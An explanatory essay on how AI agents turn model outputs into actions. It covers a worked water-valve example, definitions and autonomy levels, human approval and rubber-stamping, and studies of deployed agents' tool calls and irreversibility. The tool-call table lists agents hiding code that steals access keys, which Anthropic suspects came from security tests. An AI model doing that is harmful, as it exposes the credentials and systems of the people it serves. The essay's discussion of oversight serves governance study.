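# Agents in AI systems: governing the components that act on model outputs

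## How does a model's output become an action?

An AI agent is an automated actor that turns an AI model's outputs into actions on something outside the model. It may send an email, change a database record, buy shares or close a valve without waiting for a person to carry out the step. The best-known agents today write software. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first of these to about 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025. Much simpler automated actors have slowed trains and switched pumps on and off for far longer.

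*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, acknowledges that most AI policy discussion centres on the model, although an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the systems it can reach. It must be clear where in an AI system the action happens before it makes sense to ask whether rules should apply to the action instead of the model.

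### The parts and their order

The model, which is the trained component of the system, only turns an input from the world, such as a sensor reading, a photograph or a typed question, into an output, such as a score, a text or a proposed command. A person or another program gives the model its input and receives its output through an interface. If a person receives the output, the process pauses until they act, but an agent continues the process by calling a tool, a function that reads, analyses or changes something outside the agent. If the change is physical, the last component is an actuator, a device such as a motor, valve or brake that turns a signal into movement. Sensors then register the change in the environment, and the model receives a new input.

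In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, but found no consistent boundary between a model and a system. They propose defining a model as trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as one or more models, an interface, and the configuration that ties the parts together. Under these definitions, only a system can take input from its surroundings or influence them. They give the example of a game-playing program, in which the model produces a probability for each possible move and the rest of the system makes the move.

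A person can also be part of the chain that turns an output into an action. In 2019 the OECD, whose definitions shaped the European Union's AI Act, described an AI system as sensors, actuators and the logic between them, and allowed the sensors and actuators to be human. Sun and colleagues point out that credit-scoring software has no actuator of its own under this description, so the actuator is the bank employee who grants or refuses the loan.

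### One false alarm, four arrangements

Take an invented case. A town's water utility runs a model that receives pressure and flow readings from the pipes and returns the probability of a leak. At three o'clock one morning it returns 0.92 for the main under Mill Street. There is no leak. A contractor is flushing a hydrant, and the pressure has dropped for that reason. What happens next depends on what the utility has connected to the number:

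- Arrangement A: software stores the 0.92 in a database, and that is all.
- Arrangement B: a dashboard shows the 0.92 to the operator on duty.
- Arrangement C: a two-line program compares each number with 0.9 and, whenever the number is higher, sends the signal that closes the valve on that main.
- Arrangement D: a language-model agent, in which a model that produces text chooses the actions and their order, reads the number, checks the maintenance schedule, closes the valve and messages the repair crew.

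A, B and C use exactly the same leak model, so its errors are the same in each. D also uses this model but adds a second one that produces text. If the probabilities are accurate, about 8 in every 100 reports of 0.92 are false alarms. Changing what comes after the model doesn't affect that rate, but it does affect the consequences of those false alarms.

If the model's output goes only to a database, the eight false alarms produce eight misleading rows. Because nothing connects the output to the water supply, Mill Street loses its water only if somebody later reads its row and acts on it. The same missing connection leaves the 92 real leaks running until someone notices them by other means.

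With the dashboard, the operator can stop a false alarm from cutting off the street's water. The operator may know about the contractor or phone to find out, but may also be tired and press the button because the screen is red. Many deployed AI systems likewise leave the action to a person. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technical guidance for government, notes that traditional machine learning systems typically stop at predictions or recommendations.

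The two-line program checks only the threshold before acting, and 0.92 is above it. Whoever set the threshold at 0.9 months earlier had in effect decided what would happen on Mill Street, without knowing about the contractor. A threshold of 0.95 would have spared the street that night but left some real leaks running on others. The program cannot take the hydrant into account because neither of its lines refers to hydrants.

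Unlike the two-line program, the language-model agent can keep the valve open if the schedule lists the hydrant work and the model's next output takes account of the entry. If the contractor never filed the job, the agent shuts off the street's water and also wakes a crew. The street's supply therefore depends on a calendar entry, how the language model handles it, and any limits the utility has placed on the valve tool. This could easily be better protection than a threshold alone, but it is harder to inspect.

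An action can make things worse by changing the model's next input. Closing the valve lowers the pressure downstream, and the leak model responds to low pressure, so its next output may be 0.97 for the adjoining street. The two-line program then closes a second valve, whereas an operator who had just closed the first would know why the pressure fell.

ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates on the west coast of the United States, works much like this set-up. It detects an earthquake that has already begun and estimates its location, size and shaking intensity within seconds. When the estimate passes a threshold, ShakeAlert issues a message, which licensed partners use to warn people or trigger actions. Phone apps show people a warning, much as the dashboard does. BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail operator, uses a fixed rule. If the calculated intensity at its server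 exceeds IV on the Mercalli scale of felt shaking, the server signals trains to slow down, and people take over afterwards. The town of Grants Pass, Oregon, closes valves at its water reservoirs, according to WaterISAC's *The Benefits of USGS’s Earthquake Early Warning System for Critical Infrastructure*.

Each partner chooses its own action. *Preparing for the Big One* (Missett, 2023), a talk for water engineers, describes a utility whose reservoir valves close partly or fully in under a minute, depending on preset thresholds. Partly closing a valve is a sensible hedge because it saves some of the water if the earthquake is real and keeps some flowing if it is not. Missett also tells utilities to ask which of their candidate actions would tolerate a fault and could be reversed once the shaking stops.

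On December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to readings from five seismometers. Bad communications corrupted the data from three, one instrument malfunctioned, and one picked up local noise. Partners passed the alert to phones, and it startled people across the Bay Area. In KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*, the head of ShakeAlert operations calls it the first false delivery of its kind, and the team behind one of the apps counts more than 170 real alerts since 2019. That is a good record, but an automatic rule has only the message to act on, whereas a person with a phone can check whether anything is shaking. Any rule whose threshold the false report met would have fired as it would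 for a real earthquake.

### Inside the language-model agent

A language model receives text, and in many cases images, and produces text, so it cannot close a valve itself. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for programmers, the model "never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call a harness, performs the actions. *SkVM* (2026) places the harness between the model and the operating environment, where it registers the available tools, carries out the calls and controls how much of the conversation so far the model receives. Cohere, another model developer, documents the same division of labour.

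On Mill Street the process would run like this:

1. The harness sends the language model a text that contains the utility's instruction (investigate any leak score above 0.9 and protect the network), the score of 0.92, and a list of three tools, which look up the schedule, close a valve and send a message. Each entry gives the tool's name, its purpose and the details it needs.
2. The model returns a short piece of structured text that names the schedule tool and Mill Street. This is a tool call. So far nothing outside the model has changed.
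3. The harness picks out the name and the details, runs the matching code and gets an answer from the utility's calendar: no work planned.
4. The harness adds that answer to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model returns a second tool call, for closing valve 17. The harness sends the signal, the motor turns and the street loses its water. The harness reports the closure to the model, which returns a third call, for the message to the crew.
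6. The model returns plain text with no tool call in it, a brief account of what happened, and the harness ends the loop.

In step 5, a line of ordinary code in the harness stopped the water. If a programmer replaced that line with one that reports "valve 17 closed" without closing the valve, the model's input would be the same. As Anthropic explains, the model receives only a tool's description and the result it returns, never the code behind it. The input would also be the same if the valve jammed and its software wrongly reported success, and the agent would carry on as though the main were shut.

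Every tool call passes through the harness before it takes effect, so the harness is also a natural place for a check. Anthropic lets users of its own apps mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. A utility could let schedule lookups run freely and hold every valve closure for the operator's approval, so a person would again make the decision, as with the dashboard. The Digital Transformation Agency calls this keeping a human in the loop. In its terms, a human on the loop watches in real time and can pause or override, while a human out of the loop audits afterwards.

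Small decisions about the harness affect what happens in the street. Anthropic's loop accepts several tool calls in one response, so the command to close the valve and the message to the crew could go out together, before anything has confirmed that the valve moved. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same loop to robots but permits only one call per turn, on the grounds that physical actions and their consequences are hard to predict. In its design, the model also doesn't decide whether to evaluate the result.

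The loop normally stops when the model returns text without a tool call, but it also stops if the response reaches a length limit or the model returns a refusal. If that happens after the valve closes and before the message goes out, Mill Street has no water and the crew hasn't been notified, unless a programmer planned for this case.

The loop may also take a different course each time, whereas the two-line program gives the same answer to 0.92 every night. Gunsilius and colleagues, who study agents that analyse data, describe an agent's choice as a mathematical function of its data and a random element, which enters through the language model's responses and sometimes through the tools' results. They treat the language model, the tools and the settings as fixed parts of that function, so a utility that adds a tool has in effect a new agent to test, even though the language model has not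 changed.

Some engineers would reserve the word "agent" for this looping kind. In the broader sense, an agent is any automated actor that turns a model's output into an action, including the two-line program.

### Who builds the agent, and who can see it

The parts of such a system often come from different organisations. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a model or system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses a system under its own authority. The Mill Street utility is a deployer. If it bought its leak-response agent from a software firm, that firm is the provider of the system, and the company that trained the agent's language model is the provider of the model. If the utility wrote the agent itself, it would be both the deployer and the provider of the system.

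oneM2M, a standards body for connected devices, notes that the model can run in the cloud, apart from the agent, and that agents built on such models have no inherent access to sensor readings. The agents get these readings through tool calls. In that arrangement, the model's developer handles the text going in and out, while the valve, the operator and the street are somewhere else.

How much the developer can work out from the text varies widely. Anthropic can follow a session of Claude Code, its own coding agent, from start to finish, and it runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers. But when Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents, it had to treat each call in isolation, because the company had no reliable way to link separate requests into one agent's session. Anthropic could not determine whether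 the financial trades its model ordered ever took place, just as it could not tell from a call to close valve 17 whether the valve was under Mill Street or in a training simulator. Some agents that appeared to run alone may also have had a person reviewing their work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

A cloud company that sits between the developer and the customer can further limit what the developer sees. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out other developers' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS states in its documentation that those developers cannot see Bedrock's logs or what customers send and receive, but this is no longer true for every model. One setting now allows AWS to share customers' data with the model's developer, and some models require it. Under another setting, nothing is kept or shared. If the utility downloads a model with public weights and runs it on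 its own machines, the developer may never learn that the agent exists.

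## What makes something an agent rather than a model or an interface?

The two-line program that closes the valve on Mill Street is an agent under some published definitions and ordinary software under others. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that researchers have used the term in different ways since it entered computer science in the 1970s. They quote OpenAI, which calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic requires a language model that chooses its own steps. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares definitions from public bodies, including the OECD, the UK's Information Commissioner and Singapore. The software developer Simon Willison, in a note on *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. When a rule applies to agents, the definition it uses determines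 which systems have to follow it.

### Anything automated that acts

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) looked for a test to separate agents from programs in general. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time. The agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it senses later. It also doesn't need anyone else to supply its input or to "interpret and use its output".

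A thermostat passes this test, as Franklin and Graesser admit. It senses the temperature, and its only action, heating the room, changes its next reading. A payroll program fails because its payments don't normally change what it reads later, and because it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request fails in the same way, but one that corrects a writer's words as they appear might pass.

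By this test the valve program is an agent, since closing a valve lowers the pressure that the sensors measure next. The leak model and the dashboard aren't, because each needs something or someone else to use its output. Some condition of this kind is necessary. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. Franklin and Graesser point out that if receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting, every program is an agent. That would make every model an agent too.

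Their exclusion of the payroll program is harder to accept if the purpose is to govern automated actions. A program might stop benefit payments once a month for everyone whose fraud score, computed by a model, is above a limit. Its actions may never affect its later inputs, but it still stops people's payments without waiting for a person.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC don't include the feedback condition in their definition. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines an AI agent as an "automated entity that senses and responds to its environment" and acts to achieve its goals. "Automated" means working without human intervention under specified conditions. The European version, ISO/IEC (2026), keeps the definition unchanged, and the CCAM Taxonomy's entry *Artificial intelligence agent (AI agent)* (2025) adopts it for automated driving. A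 thermostat also meets this definition, despite the "AI" in the term, because the definition doesn't mention a model.

ISO/IEC defines autonomy much more strictly than most people who write about agents, who use the word for how far a system acts without a person's direction or approval. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A robotaxi that carries passengers all day with nobody at the wheel would be automated but not autonomous, unless it could also make such a change.

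### A language model that chooses the steps

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, published in December 2024, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, programmers fix the order of the steps in code, even if language models carry out some of them. A program that has a language model write marketing copy and then translate it is a workflow. In an agent, language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

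This narrow definition includes the language-model agent on Mill Street but excludes the two-line program, the fixed rule that slows BART's trains in an earthquake, and any robotaxi not driven by a language model. Software can therefore move heavy equipment without human involvement and still not be an agent in this sense.

The broad definition leaves out how an agent selects its actions. Lassiter and Bent describe an older distinction between reactive agents, which follow condition-action rules, and deliberative agents, which reason over an internal representation of their surroundings. A purely reactive agent can act only in situations its designers anticipated, which is why a hydrant could make the two-line program fail. However, an engineer can list everything that program will ever do, which nobody can do for the language-model agent. Both count as agents under the broad definition,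 although they need quite different tests.

Writers also switch between the two senses. oneM2M's technical report on agentic AI quotes the ISO/IEC definition, which covers thermostats, but then describes only systems that use foundation models to reason in several steps. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) take a middle position in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and operates and takes actions in an environment. This definition includes the valve program together with its leak model, excludes an ordinary thermostat, and does not specify how the system chooses its steps.

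### Degrees instead of a line

Russell and Norvig meant the notion of an agent to be a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) take a similar approach in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They compare seven definitions from computer science and identify four properties from them, grading each from 0 to 5.

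- Autonomy runs from a system that can act only as a person dictates to one that performs all its tasks without oversight.
- Efficacy combines how much the system can change with the kind of environment it works in. A simulated environment often allows a reset. In a mediated environment, the system has effects only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical environment it changes material things directly, and the changes persist.
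- Goal complexity is low for turning off a light and high for choosing a national interest rate. It rises with the number of subgoals and the difficulty of balancing them.
- Generality is the range of tasks, from one game to everything a human mind can do.

The scales have a floor. Something that pursues no goal, or cannot influence any environment, isn't an agent at all. Above the floor, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system a profile:

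| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's robotaxi | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The grades are judgements, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that their weighting of simulated, mediated and physical environments may need adjustment. Adding up the grades in a row would make no sense. The profiles do show details that a yes-or-no definition leaves out, such as how heavily a language model's efficacy depends on the tools developers attach to it.

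### Five levels, named after the user's role

Graded scales of automation are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Car makers and regulators use the SAE levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5. Feng and colleagues define their scale by what the user still has to do.

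To show the difference, the comparison uses the same model, tools, computer and request in each case. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

1. The user is an operator. The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report, and takes no action that the user hasn't requested or approved.
2. The user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over any part at any time.
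3. The user is a consultant. The agent leads the planning and the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take control directly.
4. The user is an approver. The agent turns to the user only when something blocks it, such as a missing password, a failure it cannot resolve or an action that needs the user's consent.
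5. The user is an observer. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other influence.

The levels describe a design decision. A developer can hold a very capable agent at the operator level, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. The user in this scheme may also be another AI agent, so an approver-level agent could send all its requests to software without any person approving them. Anyone who relies on the label "approver" for human oversight has to check whether the approver is a person.

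### Why the properties vary independently

An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take. Its tools, permissions and equipment determine this set, its approval settings determine its autonomy, and the model largely determines which goals it can handle. These decisions are separate and often made by different people, so one can change while the others stay the same.

Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may run in the background all day, processing large volumes of sums without supervision, so its autonomy is high although it can do almost nothing. Another agent has many tools but stops to ask for the user's feedback. Its action space is much larger and its autonomy lower. (Feng and colleagues call this capacity to carry out actions "agency", which other writers use as a synonym for autonomy.)

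In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles, AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but a simpler goal, and its moves affect nothing outside the game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a robotaxi have equally complex goals, but the robotaxi has more autonomy and moves a car through traffic.

A simple system can also have much effect on the world, though those four profiles could suggest otherwise, because efficacy never falls in them as goal complexity rises. The valve program pursues a single goal directly, so its goal complexity is 1. Its efficacy is 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix because it has limited power over a physical environment. That is as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its tools.

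An agent's autonomy still depends partly on its model and tools. A more capable model makes higher autonomy practical, and a new tool can create new occasions for the agent to ask permission. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state an agent's maximum level of autonomy. Because of this dependence, developers would have to renew the certificates whenever the agent's tools or environment changed.

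### The Agent Index's thresholds

Someone who wants to list agents has to turn these degrees back into a yes or a no. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, did this to choose 30 products for a public survey of agents and their safety documentation, starting from 95 candidates. They decline to offer a new definition. Instead, a product has to meet four agency criteria, all of them drawn from earlier work:

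- Autonomy: it makes consequential decisions without continuous input from the user. The threshold is Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3, at which a system performs most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical ones.
- Goal complexity: it can work from a high-level request without step-by-step instructions, and can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.
- Environmental interaction: it has write access to a computer, meaning that it can change things there as well as read them, and it can choose its tools.
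- Generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new, related tasks.

Staufer and colleagues equate the autonomy threshold with Feng's collaborator level. The match is loose, since a system that does most of the work and asks about critical points sounds more like the consultant level. To qualify, a product must also be prominent (for instance, because its developer is worth at least $1 billion), publicly available, usable without software engineering and suitable for general-purpose tasks.

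The table applies the agency criteria and three definitions to five cases. The thermostat is an ordinary one with a fixed setting. The trading program has a model that forecasts prices and a fixed rule that places orders. The chat assistant has no tools.

| Case | ISO/IEC's definition | Broad sense: automated, acts on a model's output | Narrow sense: a language model chooses the steps | The Index's four agency criteria |
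|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No, it has no model | No | Meets autonomy only |
| Trading program | Yes | Yes | No | Meets autonomy only |
| Chat assistant | Doubtful | No, a person uses the reply | No | Meets generality only |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Meets all four |
| Robotaxi | Yes | Yes | No, unless a language model drives | Meets autonomy; the software thresholds fit a car badly; probably fails generality |

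The coding agent is the only system that every definition classifies the same way. Even so, the Index excludes coding-only products, such as GitHub Copilot, because it separately requires products to be general-purpose. It includes Claude Code, which can do other kinds of tasks by writing code.

The thermostat would become an agent in the broad sense if it heated the house according to a trained model's predictions of when the residents will be home, with no change to the boiler or the switch. This boundary follows from an interest in what happens to the outputs of AI models, which an ordinary thermostat doesn't use.

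Whether a chat assistant is an agent under ISO/IEC's definition depends on whether a reply counts as an action. If it does, nearly all software qualifies, which is the problem Franklin and Graesser found in Russell and Norvig's definition. The answer also depends on the assistant's tools. Staufer and colleagues treat chat with web search as mainly retrieval and summary and leave it out, but 12 of their 30 entries are chat applications with more extensive tools. A product's name is therefore a poor guide, since the same assistant may be an agent only when a particular setting is switched on.

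The trading program and the robotaxi matter more, because both act without a person and can do serious damage. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. The trading program doesn't meet the Index's criteria, however much money it moves, because it has one fixed action and doesn't choose among tools. The robotaxi outranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy and efficacy, but it fits the criteria poorly, because counting tool calls is a strange way to assess a car and driving is a single domain. This isn't a defect in an index of general-purpose software products, but a law on agents that used the same thresholds would omit self-driving cars.

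### An approval that nobody reads, and a score that everybody follows

Suppose the Mill Street utility holds every valve closure for approval, and the night-shift operator approves each request without reading it. The system is designed as an approver-level agent, but of 100 closures requested after a reading of 0.92, the operator approves all 100, including about eight false alarms, so the water is shut off as often as it would be with no operator.

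Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of this level. They also observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval to proceed poses risks similar to those of a fully autonomous one. This is a problem for any scheme whose required controls increase with the level of autonomy, such as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, if the assessor looks only at the design.

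The test that Feng and colleagues propose might not expose the problem either. In this "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts its tasks without a user, and the user then becomes more involved in each round until the agent succeeds. An agent that waits for permission fails the first round but can pass as soon as somebody grants it, even if that person hasn't read the request, so it would be classified as an approver-level agent.

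The utility would learn more by counting refusals. A hundred approvals in a row, including approvals of false alarms, suggest that nobody is checking or that the operator has no way to tell a false alarm from a leak. Even then, the button is useful because the valve stays open if the operator leaves the room, and the utility could make it a real check by giving the operator more time and the maintenance schedule. But the agent is more autonomous in practice than its design suggests, and how much more depends on the people around it.

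In the reverse case, a bank's model scores loan applicants, and staff refuse everyone below 600 without exception. An applicant who scores 590 gets the same letter an automatic system would have sent. But the model isn't an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, because someone else has to use its output, and the process isn't automated in ISO/IEC's sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales describe this case better. The bank is a mediated environment, and a system that works only through people can still have an efficacy well above zero.

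It seems best not to call the score an agent. The staff's obedience depends on the bank, and a memo from the manager could end it tomorrow with no change to the software. If obedience made the score an agent, the same program could be an agent in one branch and only a model in the next. The drawback is that a rule for agents alone would not apply to the bank, and would give other firms a reason to keep one employee on hand to press the button.

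### Does the word mislead?

Some critics prefer not to call software an agent because the word suggests intention and can hide the people who configured the system. "The agent closed the valve", for example, leaves out the engineer who chose the threshold and the manager who connected the program to the valve. Staufer and colleagues concede much of this, warning that terms such as "agentic", "pursue" and "choose" may anthropomorphise AI systems and obscure their sociotechnical nature, meaning that people and organisations are part of how they work.

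The usual reply is that "agent" can describe a function. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require an agent to have humanlike mental states. A robot can cross a room and carry out complex tasks without humanlike beliefs about the room. Feng and colleagues use "intention" to mean any impetus for action, and ISO/IEC says it does not mean to anthropomorphise when it uses words such as "understanding" and "decisions". For software, even the "agenda" in Franklin and Graesser's definition is a set of goals that somebody else designed in.

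This reply deals well with the worry about intention. A thermostat is an agent in Franklin and Graesser's sense, and nobody supposes that it wants the room to be warm. The reply does less to address the worry that people are left out, since a purely functional definition still makes the software the subject of the sentence. The disclaimers are also easy to miss, because ISO/IEC's is in an introduction and the other three are in footnotes.

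An older sense of the word is more helpful. Franklin and Graesser note that an agent can also be someone who acts in place of another with permission. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain that in law, such an agent acts for a principal within a chain of authority and responsibility. This sense leads people to ask whose agent it is. In the valve example, the agent is the utility's, and the utility can say who set the threshold and who gave the program control of the valve.

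## What do deployed agents do, and how much of it can be undone?

Language-model agents mostly do software work, and most of their actions appear to be reversible. The largest counts come from two studies published in early 2026. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined the tools that developers publish for agents, while Anthropic sampled the calls that its customers' agents made. Neither study covers agents that follow a fixed rule, such as the Mill Street valve program or the server that slows BART's trains.

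An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would be about as burdensome as the harm itself. Whether an action is reversible doesn't determine how much harm it does. Nobody can unsend a meeting reminder, but a wrong one does little damage. A faulty update to a shop's website is easy to roll back, but the shop may lose a day's orders first.

### Tools that read, analyse or change things

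The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, is the most common standard for connecting agents to tools. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers one or more tools to any agent that supports the protocol. The Mill Street utility could put its schedule lookup, valve control and messaging on one server, and wouldn't have to rewrite them if it switched to another company's agent.

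Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected public MCP servers from GitHub and the Smithery registry. Removing duplicates and entries that weren't working servers left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools by their direct effect. Human checkers agreed with its label for 81% of the tools they classified.

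| Kind of tool | What it does | Examples | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reads data | Searching the web, querying a database | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Analyses data or plans | Calculators, simulations | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Changes something outside the agent | Editing a file, sending an email, steering a drone | 36.0% | 64.8% |

On Mill Street, the schedule lookup is a perception tool, and the valve control and the messaging are action tools.

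The shares in the table cover the whole period. Action tools' monthly share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Stein attributes most of the change to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Such a tool can fill in a form on almost any website, so it is hard to tell from its name what an agent will do with it.

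Agents also help build these tools. In January 2025, 6% of new servers showed signs of AI assistance in their first month, and by February 2026, 62% did.

### Why a download is not a call

Stein uses downloads to estimate usage because only the companies involved can see the tool calls. Download figures were available for 3,854 of the servers. A download records that a person or an automated process installed a server. The agent may then call its tools thousands of times or never. A coding agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine for each job may install the same server every time, while a company that keeps its own copy adds only one download. Servers that run remotely may need no download at all.

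The study also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Installing a server with eight action tools and two perception tools therefore adds eight action uses and two perception uses, even if the agent only ever reads. If the developer merged the eight action tools into one, the action share would fall even though no agent had changed its behaviour.

A few servers also dominate the figures. On NPM, one of the two download sites, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so a wrong label on one popular server could shift the result noticeably. Even with these problems, the rise from 27% to 65% is large enough to be good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that can change things. It is much weaker evidence that changes make up 65% of what agents do. For instance, a tool for running commands counts as an action tool even when the command only lists the files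 in a folder.

### Borrowing the stakes from human jobs

Stein estimated how much each action tool matters using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The language model matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks, and existing tables linked those tasks to occupations. O*NET gives each occupation a score from 0 to 100, based on a survey of workers about how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and money. Stein treats a score below 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high.

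Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. High-stakes tools exist for tasks such as filing taxes, managing medication and navigating drones, but there are few of them outside finance.

This method gives a tool the importance score of a job, even though the tool may do only a small part of that job. As Stein notes, medical tools tend to process images and do not authorise prescriptions, yet they receive the score of a medical occupation. The method can also score a tool too low. A tool that clicks on web pages looks like office software or IT, but an agent could use it to empty a bank account. The scores also depend on matching tools to specific tasks, which is less reliable than matching them to broad fields of work. The method does not measure reversibility, which Stein leaves to future work.

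Finance is the main exception to the medium-stakes pattern. High-stakes financial occupations have more action tools than the fitted curve predicts from their scores, although that curve explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations. Payment tools seem to have spread about as fast as tools in general. The number of servers that can execute payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, while the number of published tools of all kinds rose 36-fold over the same period, from about 4,900 to 177,000.

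Some of these servers pay through a company such as PayPal or Stripe, which can often refund a mistaken payment. Others transfer cryptocurrency directly, which Stein warns leaves fewer ways to reverse an error. The UK AI Security Institute has worked with the Bank of England to track these tools, which can appear on GitHub months before a large company offers the same function.

### Nearly a million calls

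Anthropic drew its 998,481 tool calls at random and published the results in February 2026. Its researchers had Claude read each call in context and judge what safeguards were present, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could reverse the action. By these judgements:

- 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
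- 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.
- 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a user's message because the agent is moderating it, while the user has no control over the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, although safeguards that customers keep outside the conversation would raise the true figures. Public documents do little to settle the question. *When Agents Act Unwatched*, a September 2026 review of 63 papers, benchmarks and other public descriptions of agents, found that 40 clearly described the agent's use of tools. But knowing that an agent made a call doesn't show who authorised it or whether any check came first.

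The 0.8% is uncertain for a different reason. Irreversible calls are so rare that a small error rate among all the other calls can produce much of the total. If Claude had wrongly marked just one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 0.8%. Any irreversible calls it missed would make the figure too low. The averages also don't show whether people approved the irreversible calls, all of which could fall within the 27% that had no apparent human involvement.

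Claude also scored each call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means that nothing much follows if the action goes wrong, and 10 means that it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent seems to be following explicit instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores:

| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
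| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that computer systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The scores are useful for comparing activities, but a score of 4.8 has no fixed meaning. Most activities had low risk scores, while autonomy varied widely. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls, including the theft of keys, came from security tests, and some of the other actions may have been simulated too.

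Cryptocurrency trading gets a surprisingly low risk score, given that Stein singles out cryptocurrency transfers as a high-stakes use. Perhaps the sums were small or the trades were simulated. The disagreement also shows how much a risk score depends on whether the scale's designer starts from the occupation or the individual call.

### From one call to a whole task

Someone who gives an agent a job cares about the whole job, which may take many calls. Suppose that each call had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of all the others. Each call would then have a 99.2% chance of being reversible. For a task of 100 calls, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be

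1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55, or about 55%.

A hundred calls is a realistic number. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. By September 2026 these contained 2 million tool calls, or about 110 per session. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) gathered 635,886 sessions from public projects on GitHub's cloud agent platform, from May 2025 to September 2026. Sessions with a usable log averaged 45.6 calls. With 45.6 calls, the same calculation gives about 31%.

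However, the calls are not independent. A customer service agent may email a customer in every task, while a coding agent may edit files for hours and make only changes that its user can undo. Within a task, one call also leads to the next, as when an agent looks up an address, drafts a message and sends it.

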